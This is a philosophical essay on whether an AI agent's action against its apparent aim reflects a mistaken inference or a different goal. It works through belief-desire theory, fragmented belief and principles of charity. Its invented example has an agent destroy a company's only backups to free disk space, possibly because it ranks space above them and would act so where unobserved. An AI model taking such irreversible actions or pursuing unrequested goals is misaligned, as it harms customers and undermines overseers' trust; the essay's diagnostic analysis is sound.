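# Mistaken inference or a different goal: two explanations of AI behavior that goes against an apparent aim

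## Why can one action be read as a mistake or as a different goal?

People explain what others do by citing their beliefs and desires, which philosophers call propositional attitudes. For example, someone took an umbrella because she thought it would rain and wanted to stay dry. Observers now explain the behavior of AI systems in the same way, and some of these systems carry out long computer tasks with little supervision. Sometimes a system acts against its apparent goal, meaning the goal it seems to have from its instructions, its statements and most of its behavior. An observer can then conclude either that the system made a mistake while pursuing that goal or that it wanted something else. A single action often fits both explanations, even though they call for different responses.

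An invented example shows how one action can fit both explanations. A company tells an AI agent (here, a language model that can open files and run commands) to free disk space on a server and keep the customer backups. The agent opens two files. According to the first, folder A holds the only backups. According to the second, deleting folder 7 also deletes the contents of folder A. The agent deletes folder 7, which frees disk space but also deletes the backups.

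Perhaps the agent took in both facts but never concluded that deleting folder 7 would destroy the only backups, or drew that conclusion and did not use it. This would be an inferential failure, which means failing to draw or use a conclusion that follows from what the system already believes.

The agent may instead have reasoned correctly, known what would happen, and gone ahead because disk space mattered more to it than the backups did. It may still have cared about the backups. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* gives the human example of a person who wants to lose weight but wants ice cream more, and who will therefore tend to eat the ice cream. So a different goal can be just a different ranking of two aims that both appear in the instructions.

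A third explanation, easily confused with an inferential failure, is that the agent had a false belief. It may have wanted what the company wanted and reasoned well, but thought that another machine held a copy of the backups. The fault would then lie in its information, and more careful reasoning from the same beliefs would not have saved the folder.

The action may also be due to chance. A language model produces its output by random sampling from a range of possible continuations, so the same agent with the same two files might delete folder 7 in one run and leave it alone in the next. Something similar happens in people. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, count speech errors, along with shivering and digestion, among the human behavior that beliefs and desires do not explain well. A single unlucky run may have no reason behind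 it. But something about the agent determines the odds, so chance is not quite a rival to the other explanations. If the agent deletes the folder in one run out of fifty, we can still ask whether unreliable inference or a weak desire to keep the backups explains that one deletion.

### Belief and desire defined together

An observer can't tell from the deletion alone which explanation is right. On one influential account, much of the reason is that beliefs and desires are defined in terms of each other. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker gave the definitions in his book *Inquiry* (1984), and Stanley quotes both in *“Assertion” and Intentionality*. An agent desires a thing when it is disposed to act in ways that would tend to produce that thing if its beliefs, "whatever they are", were true. An agent believes a thing when it is disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy its desires,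 "whatever they are", if that thing and everything else it believes were true.

A simpler theory, which appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, holds that to desire something is just to be disposed to act so as to bring it about. Critics object that this counts too much as desire, and the backup example suggests one way it might. The agent did act in a way that brought about the loss of the backups. Since the simple theory doesn't mention belief, a literal reading comes close to implying that the agent wanted that loss. Stalnaker's version avoids this by considering what the action would bring about if the agent's beliefs were true. Suppose the agent believed there was a second copy. If that belief were true, deleting folder 7 would free the space and the customer data would survive, which is what an agent with the company's goals would aim for. So the deletion is no sign that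 the agent wanted to destroy anything.

If the agent instead had no belief in a second copy and fully understood what the two files implied, it would expect deleting folder 7 to free some space and destroy the only backups. The same deletion would then be evidence that the agent ranks space above backups, because the observer has ascribed different beliefs to it.

We cannot settle the beliefs first and then work out the desires from them, because the definition of belief depends on desires as much as the definition of desire depends on beliefs. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person who believes that it is raining will tend to carry an umbrella only if she also wants to stay dry, remembers where the umbrella is and thinks that it will help. Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach both argued in 1957 that one cannot specify the behavior that goes with an attitude without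 mentioning other attitudes, a dependence known as the holism of attitudes. An action shows what an agent wants only given its beliefs, and vice versa. Holism defeated an earlier project, logical behaviorism, whose defenders hoped to translate every statement about the mind into statements about outward behavior. It does not refute Stalnaker's definitions, because they do not attempt to translate one attitude at a time, but it does mean that behavior is evidence about beliefs and desires in combination.

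The encyclopedia's example of a sycophant shows how different combinations of belief and desire can produce the same behavior. The sycophant praises the president as good and wise but believes the opposite. A sincere admirer would offer the same praise. Reversing the admirer's belief would leave her speeches unchanged if her wish to be truthful were also replaced by a wish to be in the president's favor.

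A little arithmetic makes the exchange exact. In the preference theory of Richard Jeffrey, which van Rooy, in *Some analyses of pro-attitudes*, applies to desire, the desirability of a proposition is the average desirability of the possible situations in which it is true, with each situation weighted by its probability. Let the freed disk space be worth 1 unit to the agent, let keeping the backups be worth *b* units, and let *p* be the probability, as far as the agent's choice is concerned, that deleting folder 7 destroys the only copies. If the data survive, deletion is worth 1. If they do not, it is worth 1 − *b*. The average is

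(1 − *p*) × 1 + *p* × (1 − *b*) = 1 − *pb*.

If leaving everything alone has a value of 0, an agent that picks the better option will delete the folder whenever *pb* is less than 1.

Suppose one agent shares the company's priorities and values the backups at *b* = 100, but wrongly acts as if the chance of losing them were one in two hundred. For this agent, deletion is worth 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A second agent correctly expects to lose the backups, so *p* = 1, but values them at only 0.5, less than the company does. Deletion is worth 0.5 to this agent too, so both delete the folder. Someone who knows only that the deletion was deliberate can infer that *pb* was below 1, but can't tell how much the agent valued the backups, because any value of *b* fits the choice if *p* is low enough.

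### Where the inferential failure fits

The false belief and the inferential failure are both examples of the first agent, whose *p* is far too low. With the false belief, the agent believes something untrue about a second copy, while with the inferential failure, it has two true beliefs that together imply that *p* is 1, but its choice does not reflect them.

This second case is hard to reconcile with Stalnaker's definition of belief. An agent that wants to keep the backups and deletes folder 7 does not act in a way that would satisfy its desires if both files were right. Going by the deletion alone, an observer would have to conclude that the agent does not believe both files. To argue that it does, the observer needs to point to other dispositions, for instance that the agent answers correctly when asked what folder A contains and what deleting folder 7 does. The definition allows this,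 since a disposition is more than one act. But Stalnaker's theory of what is in a belief raises a further problem. Stanley points out that it commits Stalnaker to agents who believe everything that follows from what they believe (the unrealistic property known as logical omniscience), and one common solution is to divide an agent's beliefs into separate bodies of information that guide different actions.

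In *Getting what you want*, Grant and Phillips-Brown (2019) quote Dennis Stampe's view that a desire disposes an agent to do what would satisfy it if the agent's "operative beliefs" were true. If "operative" means helping to produce this action, then the agent could have believed what both files said even though one of those beliefs, or the conclusion that follows from them, was not operative when it chose what to delete.

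Stalnaker also puts a second condition on belief. Under optimal conditions, an agent believes something only if it is true, and believes it because it is true or because of something that entails it. Stanley compares this to the way a tree's rings indicate its age. On this condition, what an agent has encountered gives an observer evidence about its beliefs besides its action, whatever the agent wants. The agent in the example opened a file according to which folder A held the *only* backups. Anyone who prefers the false-belief explanation therefore has to explain where the agent got the idea of a second copy, perhaps from an outdated note in a third file. Without such a source, that explanation looks weaker, though it remains possible because conditions may not have been optimal, and the agent may have opened the file without registering its contents.

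A stated goal can also be incomplete. Grant and Phillips-Brown describe Millie, who is eating a cookie and says that she wants some milk, but that the milk in the refrigerator is spoiled. She doesn't drink it. They argue that Millie really does want to drink milk, but has no desire that just any milk would satisfy, because agents are disposed to do what they believe will satisfy their desires. Her report was true but left out which milk would satisfy her. An instruction to free disk space leaves out at least as much. The company has in mind certain ways of freeing it, and an agent that would count any freed space as success could repeat the instruction word for word and still have a different goal. Conversely, an observer who didn't know that Millie believed the milk was spoiled could see her refuse it and wrongly conclude that she did not want milk.

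### Applying the vocabulary to machines

So far the example has assumed that software can believe and want things. Interpretationism, a view associated above all with Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, allows for this. It holds that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behavior well. Lederman and Mahowald break "well" down into accuracy (the predictions mostly come true), power (the predictions cover many independently specifiable circumstances) and tractability (the predictions are easy to work out).

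Lederman and Mahowald give the example of a falling apple. Saying that it falls because it wants to reach the ground is a tractable explanation, but it has no power, because there is no independent way to tell when the apple wants this. Explaining a person's behavior by her wish for coffee has more power, because it supports the guess that she will stop after several cups and may want coffee again tomorrow. Atomic physics would in principle predict her movements more accurately, but nobody could do the calculation. Lederman and Mahowald think interpretationists can make a similar case for large language models, which solve mathematical word problems, keep track of objects in a story and reason about social situations, all imperfectly. Describing such a model as a predictor of the next word may be accurate, but it doesn't help much in working out what the model will do.

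Interpretationism doesn't require consciousness, because it looks for patterns in behavior rather than a particular kind of inner state. Lederman and Mahowald explicitly make no claim about whether language models are conscious or intelligent. Many theorists also accept that people can have attitudes they are unaware of. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the grammar of one's own language, which speakers may in some sense know even though few could state it. Interpretationism has opponents, including those who, like Jerry Fodor, take a belief to be a physical representation inside the thinker. But someone who doubts that software literally wants anything can still ask which pattern of beliefs and desires best predicts its behavior.

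The apple example also shows the flaw in a lazy different-goal explanation. Saying that the agent wanted to delete folder 7 fits the deletion perfectly but implies nothing about what else it would do. The claim that it ranks disk space above backups is a real hypothesis, because it also applies to folders the agent has not yet encountered.

### What depends on the choice

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1979 that ascribing mental states to a machine is useful when it helps people understand the machine's past or future behavior, or "how to repair or improve it". Lederman and Mahowald cite this in support of interpretationism. The uses McCarthy lists are most of what matters to the company.

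Suppose that next week the agent comes to folder 12 and can read in a single line of a file that deleting the folder would destroy the only backups and that no other copy exists. An agent that had only failed to combine two facts should now leave the folder alone, and so should one that had wrongly believed in a second copy, if it takes the line in. An agent that cares more about freeing space than keeping backups will delete this folder too, at least if it expects nobody to stop it. If the first deletion was a rare accident of sampling, the agent will most likely leave the folder alone, and the line will have had little effect on that outcome.

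The right remedy also depends on the explanation. For an inferential failure, the company might require the agent to list the consequences of each deletion before carrying it out, and for a false belief, it should correct the records. Neither remedy helps if the agent has a different goal, and better information and more careful planning could even make matters worse by helping it find space to free. The company would then have to change what the agent pursues, probably by further training, or take away its permission to delete. If the deletion was due to chance, a second independent check before any irreversible action would help considerably.

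The explanation affects how far the company can trust the agent afterwards. If the agent made a faulty inference, the company can still rely on it for simpler jobs and take its reports as honest attempts to help. If it knowingly gave up the backups, the company has much less reason to believe it when it says the next set is safe. The explanation also affects which people get blamed, whether or not it makes sense to blame the software itself. People would blame whoever maintained the record if it was stale, whoever assigned the job if it was beyond the agent's abilities, and whoever trained the agent if it had a goal that nobody asked for.

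## How can an agent fail to act on what it already believes?

In an inferential failure, an agent believes what both files said but acts as if it had never put the two together. People often do this. But under one standard theory of belief, no such agent can exist, so an interpreter who relies on that theory will attribute a different goal to an agent that may only have failed to make an inference.

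The theory represents everything an agent believes at a given time by a single set of possible worlds, which are complete ways things might be. The set contains all the worlds that the agent's beliefs leave open. The agent believes something if and only if it is true in every world in the set. In the backup example, the backup fact is that folder A holds the only backups, and the link fact is that deleting folder 7 also deletes the contents of folder A. The problem then arises in four steps.

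1. The agent believes the backup fact, so folder A holds the only backups in every world in its set.
2. The agent believes the link fact, so in every world in its set, deleting folder 7 also deletes the contents of folder A.
3. In any world where both facts hold, deleting folder 7 destroys the only backups.
4. Deleting folder 7 therefore destroys the only backups in every world in the set, and on this theory that is all it takes for the agent to believe that it will.

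Once the agent believes the two premises, it already believes the conclusion, so there is no further inference it could fail to make.

In every world compatible with this agent's beliefs, deleting folder 7 destroys the backups, so the agent must expect to lose them. If it deletes the folder anyway, an interpreter who is sure that it believed both files must conclude that it values the free space more than the backups. She could avoid this conclusion by denying that it believed one of the files, but that would attribute the deletion to ignorance, which isn't an inferential failure either.

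Philosophers often divide the difficulty of logical omniscience into two problems. The first concerns necessary truths, such as the theorems of arithmetic, which hold in every possible world and which every agent would therefore believe. The second, which Daniel Greco calls the problem of deduction, concerns whatever follows from an agent's other beliefs. The second problem is the relevant one for folders and backups.

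The problem of deduction remains even if we give up possible worlds as a theory of what people believe. Greco's argument for this, which *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* adopts, relies only on Stalnaker's definitions. In every world where all of the agent's beliefs are true, the deletion destroys the backups, so adding that conclusion to its beliefs leaves the same set of worlds. If the agent acts in ways that would satisfy its desires in those worlds, it also meets the definition of believing that the deletion destroys the backups.

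Some philosophers add impossible worlds, in which both facts hold and the backups still survive. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz finds this unhelpful. He asks what impossible situation a chess player has in mind when overlooking an easy checkmate. No answer, such as a situation where the opponent couldn't move the bishop, seems plausible to him, and he thinks the player's problem is "one of access, not ignorance".

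### Dividing belief

Stalnaker himself responded, in *Inquiry*, by giving up the assumption that an agent has only one belief state. One belief state may explain how a person is disposed to act in one kind of situation, while a different belief state explains how they are disposed to act in another. Both dispositions can be present all along, so the person need not be switching between belief states. Later writers call the separate states "fragments" and belief divided in this way "fragmented belief."

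*Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience* (Bjerring and Tang, 2023) illustrates the proposal with a man who knows in one fragment that it is raining, and in another that rain would cancel AC Milan's game. Unless he puts the two fragments together, he can know both things without knowing that the game is off. He still counts as knowing both because, on Stalnaker's view, a person knows something if at least one fragment contains it.

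The backup agent can be in the same position. Suppose the backup fact is in the fragment that guides the agent's choice of folders to delete, while the link fact is in a fragment that guides its descriptions of how the folders are connected. The agent believes both facts, but neither fragment contains the conclusion that deleting folder 7 destroys the backups. Most folders on a server can be deleted without destroying another, so the chance of losing the backups might be one in two hundred in the fragment that guides the choice. By the earlier calculation, an agent that values the backups at 100 will then delete the folder, even though it still ranks backups above space, as the company does.

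For this explanation to work, the fragment that guided the agent's choice must have made deleting folder 7 look safe. It isn't enough that the agent overlooked something. Deletion is the better choice only if the chance of losing the backups is below one in a hundred, so an agent that valued the backups at 100 and had no idea what the deletion would do ought to leave the folder alone or check first.

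Egan gives a close human parallel in *Fragmented Models of Belief*. A friend of his was watching a film during a thunderstorm when the power to the house went out. The friend decided to check email instead and went upstairs to turn on the computer. A different goal wouldn't plausibly explain the trip, because the friend wanted to check email. Egan wants to say that the friend knew perfectly well that the computer needed electricity and that the house had none, which explains why someone in this position slaps their forehead when nothing happens. He distinguishes this failure to use a belief from ignorance, and points out that a model with a single belief state can't represent the difference, because it treats all of a person's beliefs as "always on".

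### Information available for some tasks only

Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo developed Stalnaker's suggestion into a more detailed model. They start with the example of a reverse phone book, which lists the same names and numbers as an ordinary one but sorts them by number. A reader can use it to find out immediately whose number it is, which could take hundreds of pages of reading in an ordinary phone book. What a person can do with information therefore depends on how they can access it as well as on its content.

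Human memory works in a similar way. *Fragmentation and information access* (Elga and Rayo, 2019) gives the example of Jack, who can't name the person in apartment 23-H. But if someone asks him how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he immediately replies that she is the person in 23-H. If we simply say he believed all along that she lives there, we wrongly predict that he can answer both questions, and if we simply say he didn't, we wrongly predict that he can answer neither.

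Elga and Rayo replace the yes-or-no answer with an access table, which pairs each kind of situation in which the agent has to choose or answer with the information available to it there. In Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, each row of the table contains a probability function, and the agent acts rationally if it maximizes expected utility by the probabilities in the row for its present situation. A table for the backup agent might look like this, with the value of the backups fixed at 100 throughout:

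| What the agent is doing | Relevant information available | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Saying what else would go if someone deleted folder 7 | The link fact | Answers correctly |
| Deciding whether to delete folder A | The backup fact | Leaves folder A alone |
| Deciding whether to delete folder 7 | The backup fact, but not the link fact | Deletes folder 7 |

The agent has the same desire in every row, and only the information it can use changes. Each action makes sense given that desire and the information available at the time. The deletion is a mistake because the agent had a fact that it needed but could not use. Stalnaker had already made the point that all of an agent's actions can be rational even if they are not all guided by a single picture of the world.

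The table is also more informative than saying that the agent was confused. Elga and Rayo describe a witness who confidently picks thin, bearded men out of police lineups but helps a sketch artist draw a fat man with no beard. A second witness might do the reverse. Both are confused about the beard, and both can be said to have contradictory beliefs, but the police should expect them to behave differently. Likewise, an agent that could recall the backup fact only when answering questions might delete folder A itself, which the agent in the table would never do.

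### Do fragments explain anything?

Norby argues in *Against fragmentation* that fragments are not psychologically real. Whether a person recalls something depends on how recently and how often they have recalled it, and on the cues around them. Someone who can't think of the capital of Oregon may remember it when given the first few letters. These factors affect memories individually, even when the memories belong to the same system in the brain. For example, there is good evidence that people store facts about animals separately from facts about tools, but a picture of an octopus can remind someone of what they know about octopuses and nothing about spiders. The boundaries between fragments would therefore not match the divisions that psychologists have found.

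Norby then considers fragments as only a model of behavior, and finds the model empty. Its central law would be that an agent acts on a belief whenever the fragment containing it is active. But "active" means only that the beliefs in the fragment are guiding what the agent does. In the server example, the law implies that the agent takes the link fact into account when it is disposed to do so. One could fill in the law by discovering what brings a belief into use, such as a particular cue. Norby replies that these discoveries would then explain the behavior on their own, so the fragments could be dropped.

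He also thinks that fragmentation makes belief too easy to have. Suppose a speaker says that the man with the gold tooth stole his hat. A listener who knows that the tooth isn't gold may go along with the description to keep the conversation moving. She doesn't believe that the tooth is gold, but she acts as if it were in some circumstances, and fragmentation counts that as belief. Similarly, the backup agent's correct answers about folder 7 were supposed to show that it believed the link fact, but it may only have been repeating what the file said because someone had asked about it.

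Elga and Rayo reasonably reply to the point about psychology that ordinary decision theory assigns people degrees of belief without saying how their brains produce them, and that access tables are neutral in the same way. On the charge of emptiness, they concede that a table with very specific situations would merely list what the agent does. They therefore ask for situations fine-grained enough to capture as many of the agent's rational dispositions as possible, but coarse enough to describe them systematically. Norby is right that research on cues would then supply much of the table's content. But knowing that a cue brings back the link fact isn't enough to predict what the agent will do, because that also depends on what the agent wants. An access table combines what the agent remembers with what it wants.

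They can also answer the gold-tooth objection, because they reject the rule that a belief in any one row is enough. On their view, an ordinary belief involves a cluster of dispositions, and an agent has the belief if its table predicts enough of them. An agent that could state the link fact in reply to one question, but never used it for anything else, would probably not qualify. The number of dispositions required remains vague, and this standard is stricter than the one Stalnaker used.

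These replies do not guarantee that a useful table exists for a given agent. *Belief Fragments and Mental Files* presents the risk as a dilemma in which fragments threaten to be "either explanatorily lightweight or empirically refuted". For someone trying to interpret the deletion, a hypothesis that evidence could refute is much better than one that explains little.

### Failures inside a single belief state

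Bjerring and Tang raise a different problem. Each fragment is still a set of possible worlds, so the agent remains logically omniscient within it. This does no harm when there are two facts and each can have its own fragment. But suppose the agent reads a list of forty lines, according to which deleting folder 7 also deletes folder 8, deleting folder 8 also deletes folder 9, and so on up to folder 47. The agent answers questions about any line correctly but does not realize that deleting folder 7 will delete folder 47. If the forty lines are in one fragment, the four-step argument implies that the agent does believe this. To avoid that result, a defender of fragments has to spread the lines over several fragments, even though the agent read them together and can use any of them.

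Bjerring and Tang call this extreme fragmentation and object that it would allow anything. If fragments can be that small, we can no longer expect someone who knows that Rome is hot, and that Rome has many fountains if it is hot, to conclude that Rome has many fountains. Elga and Rayo's model reduces the problem by letting new information become available as the agent's attention moves, so no single row has to contain the whole chain. That seems right for an agent that looks at a few lines at a time, but it is less convincing for one that has the whole list in view.

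Even a famous example of fragmentation has this difficulty. The philosopher David Lewis once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railroad ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He explained this by saying that his beliefs about the two directions belonged to different fragments, both of which included the belief that the street and the railroad were parallel. But the fragment about the street must then also contain the conclusion that the railroad does not run north to south, because this follows from the other beliefs in that fragment. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* points out that Lewis may not have been disposed to act on that conclusion in any situation.

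The alternative proposed there is to look for the failure in how a system processes its representations. In Stalnaker's own example, a simple machine receives two whole numbers. One component registers whether the first is odd or even, and another does the same for the second. Together they carry the information whether the sum is odd or even, but the machine's behavior can't depend on that information until someone adds a third component that compares the two results. On this account, having access to information means being disposed to make some behavior depend on it under given conditions. The original machine lacked access to whether the sum was odd or even because its processing lacked a step, so explaining the failure doesn't require crediting the machine with two conflicting or separate pictures of the world.

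The backup agent could have failed in the same way even with both facts in a single belief state. Perhaps before each deletion it checked whether that folder held the only copy of anything. Folder 7 didn't, so the agent deleted it. To avoid the loss, it also needed to look up what else would be deleted with folder 7 and run the same check on folder A, but it didn't. Its beliefs implied that deleting folder 7 would destroy the backups, but its choice didn't depend on that implication. Its desire to keep the backups still influenced its behavior, because that desire is why it checked folder 7.

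Fragmentation and processing lead to different predictions. If an agent fails because it missed or didn't finish a step, it should do better with more time and worse as the chain of links gets longer, even when all the facts are in front of it. If it fails because its beliefs are divided between tasks, more time may not help much, but changing the question should, as it does for Jack. A defender of access tables can say that processing just explains why an agent's table looks the way it does. This reply works for the two files but not for the forty lines, because a coherent row of the table contains too much there, while the processing account has no trouble with the case.

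The processing account also has gaps. We know how Stalnaker's machine works because he stipulated it, but an account of a real mind or AI agent needs evidence about the steps it carries out and what limits them. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* acknowledges this, and also that there is not yet a general rule for determining what a system believes from what it can access. Stalnaker allowed for both kinds of explanation, which seems sensible for the backup example until someone has examined how the agent fails.

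### When fragments protect any goal

Both accounts preserve the original desire, but they may do so too easily. Suppose someone insists that the agent values the backups at 100, or at a million. Whenever the agent destroys some, they can add a row to its access table that covers only that deletion and gives a tiny chance of loss. They can always do this, because however highly the agent values the backups, a low enough chance of loss makes deletion the better choice. The processing account can be abused in the same way, by claiming after each loss that the agent must have skipped a step.

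Suppose an agent decides ten times whether to delete a folder, with the same space and the same backups at stake each time. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible records of its decisions. A table with a separate row for each decision can fit all of them, so it rules out nothing. Now suppose the interpreter sorts the decisions in advance into two rows, one for folders that hold backups and one for folders whose deletion removes backups somewhere else. The agent should then treat all the decisions in a row alike, so only four of the 1,024 records fit. If the actual record is one of those four, that is evidence for the division.

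Division doesn't by itself favor a mistake over a different goal. Elga and Rayo mention that each row could have its own values as well as its own probabilities. An interpreter could then hold that the agent understood the consequences every time, but valued the backups at 100 when answering questions and at 0.5 when deleting folders. Egan (2021), in *Comments on Elga and Rayo*, welcomes the idea of fragmented values and asks what such models would look like and how to assess their rationality. Someone who attributes the behavior to fragmented belief therefore has to show that the agent's information varies between situations while its desire stays the same.

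To do that, the ascription must first specify the kind of situation in which information is unavailable to the agent, in terms that also cover folders it hasn't encountered yet. "It ignores what a deletion does to other folders" meets this requirement, but "it forgot about folder 7" covers only one folder. Each fragment must also guide the agent's behavior in some situations. If the backup fact is available when the agent chooses what to delete, it should refuse to delete folder A directly, even though that would free space.

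The gap should also appear when it works against the supposed rival goal. Suppose the company asks for the single deletion that frees the most space, on a server where deleting one small folder also clears a huge one that contains nothing of value. An agent that ignores links between folders when choosing deletions should miss the small folder, while an agent that understands the links and cares mainly about space should choose it. If the agent overlooks links only when backups are at stake, a fragment is a poor explanation of its behavior.

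Finally, the agent should spare the backups once the missing information is available at the moment of choice, as in the single line about folder 12. If the agent reads that line, shows in its next steps that it is using the information, and deletes the folder anyway, the defender can still propose another fragment in which the line has no effect. But the new fragment would need its own independent evidence, and each one added without it brings the explanation closer to the table with ten rows.

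## Do principles of charity favour the mistake or the different goal?

Before collecting evidence for or against a fragment, an interpreter has to decide which attitudes to try first. Philosophers have proposed rules for this, called principles of charity, which tell the interpreter to ascribe attitudes that make an agent largely right or reasonable. These principles don't necessarily favour explaining the backup agent's deletion as a mistake, because an interpreter can be charitable about what the agent wants or about how sensibly it acts, and in this example more charity about one means less about the other.

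### Lewis's two principles

In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) imagines someone who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, including his movements and history. Lewis asks how those facts determine what Karl believes, desires and means, and proposes six constraints on the answer, all drawn from common sense. Four concern Karl's language. The other two, charity and rationalization, apply directly to the deletion.

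Under the principle of charity, the interpreter should represent Karl as believing what he ought to believe and desiring what he ought to desire. She has to judge this by her own opinions, since Lewis remarks that going by opinions she doesn't hold would hardly be better. Under the rationalization principle, the beliefs and desires she ascribes to Karl must give him good reasons for what he does. Lewis would like to state this principle in terms of decision theory. Karl's action should have the highest expected utility, according to his total system of beliefs and desires, of all the things he could have done at that moment.

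Suppose the company is the interpreter. It thinks that anyone who has read both files ought to expect the loss, so *p* = 1, and ought to value the backups at 100. By the earlier calculation, deletion is then worth 1 − 100 = −99. An agent with the attitudes it ought to have would have left folder 7 alone. This agent deleted the folder, so the company can't interpret the agent as having all of those attitudes.

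| Interpretation | Chance of loss, by the agent's beliefs | Value of the backups | Worth of deletion | What the company gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inferential failure | 1, implied by the two files | 100 | −99 | A good reason for the act |
| False belief | 1 in 200 | 100 | 0.5 | A true belief about the backups |
| Different goal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | The desires the agent ought to have |

If nothing in the agent's records could have given it the idea of a second copy, we can rule out the false belief as an explanation. Charity then favors the inferential failure, which lets us still attribute good desires to the agent, while rationalization favors the different goal, which lets us still attribute a good reason to it. Dividing the agent's beliefs into fragments slightly reduces this conflict, because the deletion then made sense given the information available at the time. But Lewis's test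 uses the agent's total system of beliefs, and the deletion was still a blunder given all of those.

Lewis does not say which principle should take priority when they conflict. He expects Karl to satisfy them only "for the most part, more or less", and he accepts that sometimes no interpretation will fit them all and several compromises will be possible.

Lewis's more careful version of charity allows for Karl's history, so the interpreter should not credit him with beliefs he has had no reason to hold, and should even ascribe errors that she would have made with his evidence and training. If an agent had an outdated note about a second copy, the interpreter could then charitably ascribe the false belief that the copy exists. Lewis treats desires similarly, and suggests looking for one set of basic values that would produce our desires when combined with our beliefs, and Karl's desires when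 combined with his. So an agent that wrongly thought a full disk would shut down a hospital might rank disk space above backups while sharing all of the company's basic values.

The careful version of Lewis's principle still counts against attributing different basic values, but doesn't rule it out. Lewis notes that training can affect both how a person reasons and what he values for its own sake. Karl may or may not have learned to avoid hasty generalization, or "to like raw eel". An agent that never learned to check links between folders is like a Karl who generalizes hastily, and one that learned to value empty disks is like a Karl who likes eel, so the principle allows either explanation.

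*Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* raises the objection that, on one reading of the two principles, anything Karl does trivially confirms them, so they help us describe his behavior but not understand it. This seems right for a single deletion, since each row of the table can be supported by at least part of what Lewis says. The objection is less convincing for a long record of behavior, because the same value for the backups then has to give the agent good reasons for most of what it does, and many values will fail to do so.

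### Consistency, humanity and rationality

Donald Davidson, whose work Lewis was partly responding to, hoped to find the person he was interpreting "consistent, a believer of truths, and a lover of the good", as judged by the interpreter. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* divides his principle of charity into a principle of coherence, which concerns how a speaker's attitudes fit together, and a principle of correspondence, which concerns how they fit the world. The backup agent can't meet all three of Davidson's conditions. If it believed the truth about both files, then either its action was inconsistent with its attitudes or it didn't love what the company calls good.

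Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas, in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, explain that Davidson regarded charity as part of what interpretation is, rather than an optional policy. The principle therefore counts strongly against an interpretation on which an agent is wrong about nearly everything. It does little to decide between a mistaken inference and a different goal, because a single bad inference or unusual ranking of goals leaves most of the agent's attitudes sensible.

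The order in which the interpreter works can matter more. Lewis sketches a method based on Davidson's that settles Karl's beliefs first, largely from what he says, and then adjusts his desires until they rationalize his behavior. An investigator might do the same with the backup agent. The investigator would ask it what the two files said, get correct answers, credit it with full knowledge of the consequences, and only then work out what it wanted. Because the beliefs are already settled, the investigator can adjust only the desires, and is bound to conclude that the agent had a different goal. Lewis doubts this method partly because it never uses the rationalization principle to correct the beliefs. He prefers to work out beliefs and desires together, treating speech as one more kind of behavior to explain.

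Richard Grandy proposed another standard, the principle of humanity, in *Reference, meaning, and belief* (1973). Under this principle, an interpreter should ascribe attitudes that connect with each other and with the world much as her own do. Dennett, as quoted in MDWiki's *Principle of humanity*, describes these as the attitudes "one supposes one would have oneself in those circumstances". Grandy's example is a party guest who says that the man with a martini is a philosopher. The man in plain view is drinking water from a martini glass and is not a philosopher, but a philosopher whom the guest can't see is drinking a martini in the garden. An interpreter trying to maximize true belief would favor taking the remark to be about the man in the garden. Grandy thinks the guest more likely has a false belief about the man he can see, because we can explain that belief but couldn't explain a true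 belief about the man in the garden.

To apply the principle of humanity to the server case, we ask whether a person could have done what the agent did, and why. An administrator who read one file in the morning and the other in the afternoon could easily delete folder 7 by mistake, and few administrators would knowingly destroy a customer's only backups to make room. So the principle favors the mistake, but this depends on the person's circumstances. A knowing deletion would also be easy to understand from a contractor who was paid by the gigabyte and whose work nobody checked.

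Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, starts by assuming that the agent is rational. If a chess computer is too complicated to predict from its program, its opponent can work out the best move given the computer's goals and information, and expect that move. When such a prediction fails, people first revise what they think the system knew or how it weighted its goals, as when they conclude that someone must not have heard, and only later question its rationality as a whole. In this order, they would consider a missed file or a different ranking of space and backups before general irrationality. Unlike Lewis's charity, this approach does not protect the assumption that the agent has good intentions, although accepting that it skipped a single step is a much smaller concession than accepting that it is irrational as a whole.

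A decade later, Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, gave the interpreter more guidance. She should ascribe the beliefs and desires that the system ought to have, given its situation and purpose, and she needs a special story before ascribing a false belief or a bizarre and harmful desire. If someone watched a gun being loaded and then says he didn't know it was loaded, we want a very good story before we believe him. The agent opened both files, so explaining the deletion by ignorance needs a story too. Dennett also starts by assuming perfect rationality and revises downward "as circumstances dictate", so ascribing a failure of reasoning needs some support from the circumstances. Ignorance, faulty reasoning and a different goal therefore each need a story to explain the deletion, and Dennett's rules do not supply one.

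### How rational does an agent have to be?

Dennett had asked how we could choose a standard of rationality below perfection. Cherniak (1981), in *Minimal Rationality*, replies that we never used the perfect standard. A creature that met it could draw every useful conclusion from its beliefs and would find most of mathematics trivial. Many people accept the axioms of number theory and want to know whether Goldbach's conjecture follows from them. Nobody has found out, but we don't conclude that these people reject the axioms.

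Requiring no rationality at all would be just as bad, because someone who believes that it is raining and that rain will break the dam might then do anything, and we could predict nothing by ascribing those beliefs. Cherniak therefore requires an agent to attempt some, but not necessarily all, of the actions that would tend to satisfy its desires if its beliefs were true, and to draw some of the useful conclusions from its beliefs. He also requires it to avoid enough of the inappropriate actions, because otherwise a creature behaving at random would eventually qualify as having any beliefs and desires we chose to ascribe to it.

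An agent that leaves folder A alone, checks most folders before deleting them and reports accurately on the backups may easily meet Cherniak's standard of minimal rationality. If it does, one deletion doesn't rule out that it valued the backups and believed both files. This removes one argument for a different goal, that the agent had the information and so must have wanted the result. But it isn't an argument for the mistake, because an agent that ranks space first can be minimally rational too.

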